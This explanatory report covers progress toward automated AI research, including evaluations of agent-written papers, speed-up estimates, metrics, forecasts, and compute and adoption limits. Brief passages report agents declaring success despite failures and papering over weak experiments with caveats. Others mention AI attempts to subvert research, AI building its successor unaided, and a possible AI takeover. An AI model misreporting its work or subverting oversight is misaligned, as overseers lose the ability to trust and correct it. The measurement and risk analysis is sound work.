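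Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS, to write down their main research questions. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments and full web access to write a paper answering each question. The original researchers graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It avoids the noise of ordinary peer review, in which two NeurIPS committees given the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. It also prevents a company from submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only those accepted.

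The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers outright, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World reports that one grader, David Africa, called the choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary, reports that the agents proposed directions that closely matched those of the human researchers, and that the graders found them impressive. The main difficulty came later, when the agents rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, even though they finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

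Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running the better experiments they needed. Current models can therefore often recognise weak research even when they can't fix it.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Africa is also one of the evaluation's co-authors. Weak software around the model doesn't seem to explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers. Stronger models have since come out, and the team plans to test some of them.

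*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar failures in an earlier attempt, in which a group of agents tried to write four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three of the four attempts failed. Recurring problems included declaring success despite obvious failures and "weak scientific taste" in designing experiments.

The gap had not closed by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Over the same period, the length of checkable tasks that models can complete kept growing exponentially.

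### Choosing the problem

People still set the direction of research at both companies. OpenAI says that its staff decide what to prioritise, which results to pursue and whether to scale up or release a system. When it sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share in both January and August 2026, though output in every category had grown. This measure probably understates AI's influence on planning, because a decision about what to study next takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. A researcher who asks a model for advice and follows it would barely show up in the data.

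Anthropic agrees that choosing problems is still a human strength, but doubts that relying on people for this will slow progress much. It argues that big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of that work, each person can direct much more of it. Anthropic adds that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and acquire later.

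The field's history partly contradicts the claim about incremental progress. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two advances, one of them the Transformer. If the next decade is similar, an AI workforce that is excellent at small improvements would still depend on people for much of the gain. But even rare ideas need many experiments before anyone can tell that they work at scale, and agents greatly reduce the human time those experiments take.

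### How much faster researchers work

None of these measurements shows how much more research a person gets done with AI. The simplest way to estimate that is to ask researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

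There is good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use it. The tools are long out of date, so the trial no longer shows how useful AI is, but it remains the clearest evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up.

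METR later tried to repeat the trial, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the new data. Programmers from the original group now seemed to work about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the result was also consistent with no gain. People become less willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful, and many programmers kept certain tasks out of the trial because they were unwilling to do them without it. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped them most, so the trial may well have underestimated the benefit.

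Surveys can still be useful if the questions are good. METR (May 2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the results of the research instead. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimates. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for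 about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. It mainly concerns well-specified tasks, where AI progress is fastest. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the assessors were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

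If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.
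- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the experiments don't increase, the gain from researchers has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
- Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra allows for this by raising the estimate to about 10.

Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times by then, which is surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second step depends heavily on how much researchers matter compared with experiments. If researchers account for a third of the research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest, the gain has to be the cube, or 8 to 27 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

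### What companies could measure instead

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics to replace this patchwork. They don't expect any one metric to be reliable alone, and want companies to combine measures with different weaknesses.

Several of the metrics are ordinary business records. A company can count its researchers, report how it divides its chips between uses, and calculate how its research budget is split between people and capital such as computing power. If AI is replacing researchers, the share spent on people should fall. A researcher who no longer writes code but spends all day checking it is not much closer to being redundant, so companies could also record how researchers spend their time. Those records would show which parts of the job AI has taken over and which still slow down the rest.

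Other metrics concern judgement and direction-setting, which the companies' published figures hardly cover. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions and keeping lists of what AI systems have permission to do. They also want companies to log attempts by AI systems to subvert the research process, and to examine past faults to see whether human or automated reviewers should have caught them. If AI use in important decisions and the number of faults in AI-produced work rose together, they would see this as a serious warning.

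They recommend that companies also use staff surveys, tests and randomised trials to compare safety research with capabilities research, because AI may speed up one more than the other. Governments could collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. Some of this has begun, with OpenAI's November report covering how its researchers divide their time and how the cost of its agents compares with that of its staff.

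Even with good measurements, a company has to decide when to act on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't say at what level automation becomes excessive. Anthropic does have a threshold for the effect of automation. It is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

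The threshold has proved difficult to apply. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

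## Forecasts of when it might happen

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because people are forecasting different events. Some forecasts are for an automated AI researcher, a system that can do the work of a company's research staff. Others are for AI that builds its own successor without human help, for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs (self-sustaining acceleration), or for superintelligence.

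None of these milestones guarantees the next. A system might build its successor unaided, but more slowly than people and AI working together would. Even if progress accelerated, the gains might be limited to the abilities that improve AI algorithms. Many well-known forecasts are about general AI or AI+, which come before superintelligence, possibly long before.

### The old predictions

Chalmers collected four earlier dates in 2010 and added his own view.

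| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong, though he had dropped the estimate by 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Still open, and some researchers think it has happened |
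| Chalmers, 2010 | Would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100 | Probably too slow |

Chalmers distrusted the early dates because of how Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had reached them. Yudkowsky had extrapolated the growth of computing power, but Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil relied on estimates of when people could emulate a whole brain, which Chalmers believed most neuroscientists considered too optimistic.

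He was right that faster computers alone would not be enough. But the Transformer arrived only seven years after his paper, and more computing power made systems that used algorithms of that kind far more capable. Kurzweil may be right about the date even though nobody has emulated a brain.

### Automated researchers and self-built successors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal" and that the company might fail to meet it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Although a goal is not a probability, OpenAI says it met its earlier goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026.

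For the second event, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30 per cent. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described telling a system to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do the work.

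Clark argues that AI can already do most of the engineering in AI development, and that the rest is following. In September 2024, the best system could use papers' code to reproduce the results of about 21.5 per cent of the papers in the hardest part of one test. By December 2025 the figure was 95.5 per cent. In another test, agents fine-tune small models to raise their benchmark scores. In spring 2026, the models tuned by the best agents averaged 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human researchers had produced.

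He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, and he counts it as mildly bad news that AlphaGo's "move 37", from 2016, is still the standard example of machine insight. He keeps his forecast because he thinks an uncreative system could still improve itself, only more slowly, so the forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes some of the most closely watched forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a company that automates its research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. The group has since moved its dates later and then earlier again.

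In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of Lifland's models gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder. An update a month later moved it to 2029, with an 80 per cent range from 2026 to 2052. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

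In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way of estimating that date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making engineers twice as fast and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He also guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. The table applies his method to two other starting points, his rough lower bound and the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

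| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The present speed-up is very uncertain, but the date changes by less than three years across its whole range. The date depends more on the doubling time. If that were ten months, the date in the middle row would be early 2030.

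Lifland, Halstead and colleagues last revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, calculates that AI itself was responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Human researchers could still be useful then, because the comparison leaves out teams that combine the two.

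They reached this date in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May as well makes the date later, because growth is then slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

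These methods are less independent than they look, because most of the new evidence comes from one company, and METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers. If a result was very unlikely under a model, that is also some reason to doubt the measurement, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues may be right to distrust their old model, but a forecast that moves by a year or more after a single report depends heavily on that report.

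### Acceleration

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It asked them how likely effective compute was to grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

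A threefold acceleration wouldn't have to be self-sustaining. It could come from a burst of spending on chips, though both groups thought that unlikely and expected any rapid gains to come mostly from post-training. The two-year period also has to end before 2029, so it must either have begun already or begin almost immediately. METR's newer estimate of a doubling at Anthropic isn't directly comparable with the threefold threshold, because it compares recent progress with 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in the pilot's baseline years.

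The forecasters also estimated how likely the same acceleration would be if AI were outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, but the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5. The experts put the probability of a threefold acceleration above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. With so few participants, one or two people could shift these medians considerably.

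The two groups differed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

### General AI and superintelligence

The largest regular survey of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters for predictions every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from April and May 2026. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical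 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote the 2050 figure without that condition. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

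Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their standard for ability is higher than the panel's, so a looser definition can't explain why their date is so much earlier. Some of the difference comes from timing, since the panel answered before the summer and autumn results. Some may come from the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. That assumption matters because more than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But most of a gap of more than twenty years must come from disagreement about how soon AI that is excellent at AI research would become excellent at everything else.

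In January 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2034. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. That forecast is about losing control, which could happen before superintelligence or without it.

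### What happened to recent forecasts

Forecasts made since late 2024 have mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. The table draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and on *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Todd scores his own predictions and other people's. The programming forecast comes from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

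| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard competitive programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
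| Longest task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. AI did so in 2026.

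An early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60 per cent by 2040, and well-calibrated forecasters should expect things to move faster than their medians about half the time, but here nearly everything did. Faster progress in mathematics and coding would affect most of the rows at once, so the five mistakes aren't independent. Todd says he was too slow largely because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between that trend and the older one.

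Company forecasts have been both too cautious and too ambitious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Within a year, its models had solved hundreds of open problems. In March 2025, Anthropic expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). Current systems arguably meet that standard in mathematics, but there is little comparable evidence for most other fields.

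*AI 2027* has held up better than its critics expected. In August its authors estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. But China has not merged its AI projects into the national effort the scenario describes, and AI was no more prominent in the public mind than before, according to the survey the authors had chosen as their measure.

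Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. The large errors have been in forecasts of what AI can do, especially on tasks where people can check the answers.

### The case for a near date

The simplest argument for a near date extends a trend. In Clark's figures, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. That is ten and a half doublings in roughly four years, or one every four to five months. At that pace, task length would reach a working month (about 160 hours) in the summer of 2027 and a working year around the end of 2028.

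This assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks resemble research. It also requires choosing how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace researchers or engineers, and nobody knows how long that is. In April Kokotajlo cut the task length he required for an automated coder from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because a new model had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone made his forecast about six months earlier.

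The other main argument is that people are doing less and less of the work, and it is strongest for engineering. But the conclusion that people will soon be unnecessary also assumes that the remaining work will be automated too, and that work may remain because it is harder. In 2026, agents were still bad at deciding when to trust a result and when to change course.

It is unclear how much faster progress would be even if AI research were completely automated. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball treats substantial automation of AI research as a near-term prospect, but he considers outcomes ranging from finding efficiency gains 20 per cent faster to finding them ten times as fast. He thinks a tenfold speedup is unlikely because human researchers may already have been finding most of the worthwhile gains.

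### The case for a later date

Good and Yudkowsky were badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates based on one trend. Their failures are weaker evidence that today's forecasters expect an intelligence explosion too soon, because when recent forecasters were wrong, they mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. Good had no working example to measure, while today's forecasters have years of data on systems that already do part of the job, though they still have to guess how the rest will go.

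Growth in computing power will probably slow within a few years because of the costs and construction times that Epoch AI and others have described. Ball adds the sceptics' point that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about ten times as much compute. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing inputs, and once the supply of chips grew more slowly, an automated researcher would have to make up the difference with better algorithms. This is a strong argument against extending today's trends to 2035, but a much weaker one against extending them to 2027 or 2028, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use then.

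Some of the most prominent forecasters also have a commercial interest in what they predict. Axios called Anthropic's publicity about self-improvement partly "a positioning play", and a company raising money benefits if investors think its product will soon be decisive. Todd's scores suggest how much to discount such claims. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If the goal Altman set in October 2025 slipped in the same proportion, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. The discount should apply more to the leaders' judgement than to the public test results Clark cites, which other people can check.

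Slow adoption across the economy is a reason to expect AI to affect jobs and output late. AI research could still be automated sooner, because an AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it exists.

### What should change a forecaster's mind

Success on long, open-ended research projects would be the most informative result, because the evidence for automation is weakest there. Agents failed the evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues. If they began to pass such tests regularly, with graders who didn't know which papers came from AI, sceptics should move their forecasts earlier. Another score near 100 per cent on a benchmark with checkable answers should change those forecasts much less. The pilot's participants said the same about RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks that many already expected AI to master by 2027.

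In May 2026, Clark thought that within a year or two an AI might train its successor from start to finish, at least if the model was well below the frontier. If nobody has done this by mid-2028, even with a small model, his figure for the end of that year will look much too high.

The most useful evidence of acceleration would be continued fast progress at several companies while their staff and computing power grew more slowly. The November revisions would lose most of their support if growth in scores on Anthropic's capability index slowed to its pace before October 2025, or if other developers showed no similar speed-up. The revisions can also be tested soon, because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If companies still depended on human researchers in 2028 without having deliberately slowed down, that would count heavily against the forecasters'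 methods.

A lack of visible change in everyday life would be weak evidence either way. Ball compares the public to someone at the roadside who may not notice much difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300.

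## What rapid deployment of general AI would require

If a company finished building general AI tomorrow, the company would still need enough chips to run it. Users would need ways to check its work, machines for physical jobs, and permission from regulators, and organisations would have to adapt to using it. General AI could do much of the world's work within a few years only if all of this happened in that time.

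### Enough chips

An AI agent works by producing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of agents the world can run depends on how many tokens its chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that the chips run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with public weights, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

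The Blackwell chips' output depends heavily on how much the model has to read. They can produce about 6 billion tokens a second if the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, but only about 500 million if it reads 128,000, as an agent might when working through a large set of files.

The table extends these figures to the end of 2026. It assumes that other chips are as efficient as the Blackwells and that capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates. It also assumes that a fifth of the capacity runs agents and the rest goes to training, experiments and other uses. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the same fraction as a conservative guess for the share of compute that earns revenue. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, so it supplies as many hours as 4.2 people who work 40 hours each.

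| Step | Reading 128,000 tokens | Reading 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | 0.5 billion tokens a second | 6 billion |
| All AI chips, end of 2025 (divide by 0.4) | 1.25 billion | 15 billion |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 (multiply by 3.4) | 4.25 billion | 51 billion |
| The fifth that runs agents | 0.85 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Agents at any moment (divide by 35) | 24 million | 290 million |
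| Full-time workers (multiply by 4.2) | 100 million | 1.2 billion |

The most capable models need more computing power than this. Li and Bye estimate that all the chips made possible by memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. Many of those chips don't exist yet. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips from 2025 and 2026 make up a little over a third of the three-year total, enough to match 50 million to 250 million workers. A fifth of that computing power would match 10 million to 50 million.

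Existing chips could therefore support tens of millions of full-time AI workers using the best models, or hundreds of millions using cheaper ones, compared with about 100 million human knowledge workers in the United States. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated only 6.8 million AI workers in March, but calculated that they could produce as much code and text as 68 million to 680 million people because they write so quickly. Agents that must click through ordinary desktop software lose this advantage because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person.

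None of these estimates is for general AI, which might need much more computing power per hour than current models but would also get cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A system that could replace only ten million workers at first might replace far more two years later on the same chips.

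### Electricity, construction and customers

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If those chips had only run agents, the first column of the table implies they could have supported about 150 million full-time workers. At that rate, a billion workers would need about 67 gigawatts. The estimates for top-tier models are two to ten times lower than those in that column, so a billion of those workers would need roughly 130 to 670 gigawatts. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

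Better hardware and software will reduce these figures. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. But *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out that the total depends on how many tokens a piece of useful work takes, which few people have measured. If AI did work equivalent to half the world's labour, running it could use more electricity than forecasts based on training or current data-centre growth suggest.

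At 3.4-fold growth a year, capacity rises tenfold in just under two years. Companies can grow that fast only if they order data centres, power supplies and chip-factory equipment well in advance, because the largest projects take several years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in investment, chips and energy can continue until 2030, but names supply shortages, investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not. Local opposition is already a political issue. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting *The New York Times*, describes protests in many American communities over data centres' effects on electricity prices, water supplies and the environment.

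Builders also need customers. Li and Bye calculate that if AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At current prices, customers would have to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion to use just a fifth of the computing power they project. Companies could therefore end up with more agents than customers will pay for. Epoch AI found the opposite risk in May, when demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

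### Reliable work and ways to check it

In November 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the researchers' own jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. General AI would meet that standard by definition, but customers would still need evidence that it did so in their own line of work.

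Small error rates add up over a long job. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it does so only 36 per cent of the time. People make mistakes too, but their colleagues learn which kinds to expect. An AI system may do difficult work flawlessly and then make an error that no experienced person would think to look for.

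Checking and redoing AI's work uses up some of the time it saves, however fast the model is. Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to write a report, and AI can write it in minutes. If checking it takes two hours, the analyst's output rises at most fourfold. If one report in five is so bad that the analyst has to write it from scratch, the average time rises to 3.6 hours, and output is only about 2.2 times the original.

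Tests before release can also mislead. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but did much worse in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor usually suspected an infection. A hospital could discover the problem only by comparing the tool's warnings with what happened to its own patients.

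AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past faults on its website before they reached users. Even when AI finds problems faster, someone still has to fix them. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and repairing them became the main delay.

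After an AI has processed a few thousand invoices correctly, an employer can reasonably check only one in a hundred. It takes much longer to build such a record for decisions that are rare or whose results appear only after years, such as the design of a bridge or a company's long-term strategy. General AI would probably spread first where mistakes do little harm and are discovered quickly.

### Reorganising firms

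By late 2026, many people had tried AI at work, but few organisations relied on it heavily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, and that this share had not increased.

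*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI, a much higher share than in the Census figures, probably in part because most American businesses are very small. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, it would raise their output over a 40-hour week by only about 4 per cent.

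It isn't surprising, then, that nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity. Yotzov and colleagues report that the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Neither group expected general AI to take over most of the work.

The best-known historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

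In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried its motion to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order in which the work moved through the factory, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The change required new buildings, new equipment and people who knew how to run such a factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old factory that still made money. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated only in the 1920s.

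Most companies still use AI much as factory owners used their first electric motors, without reorganizing the work around it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", consisting mostly of subscriptions. An insurance company might give its staff a chatbot but leave its claims procedure unchanged. A letter to a customer then takes two minutes to write instead of twenty, but still waits three days for a manager's approval. To save those three days, the company has to decide which claims AI may settle alone, how to handle complaints, and what the manager should do instead.

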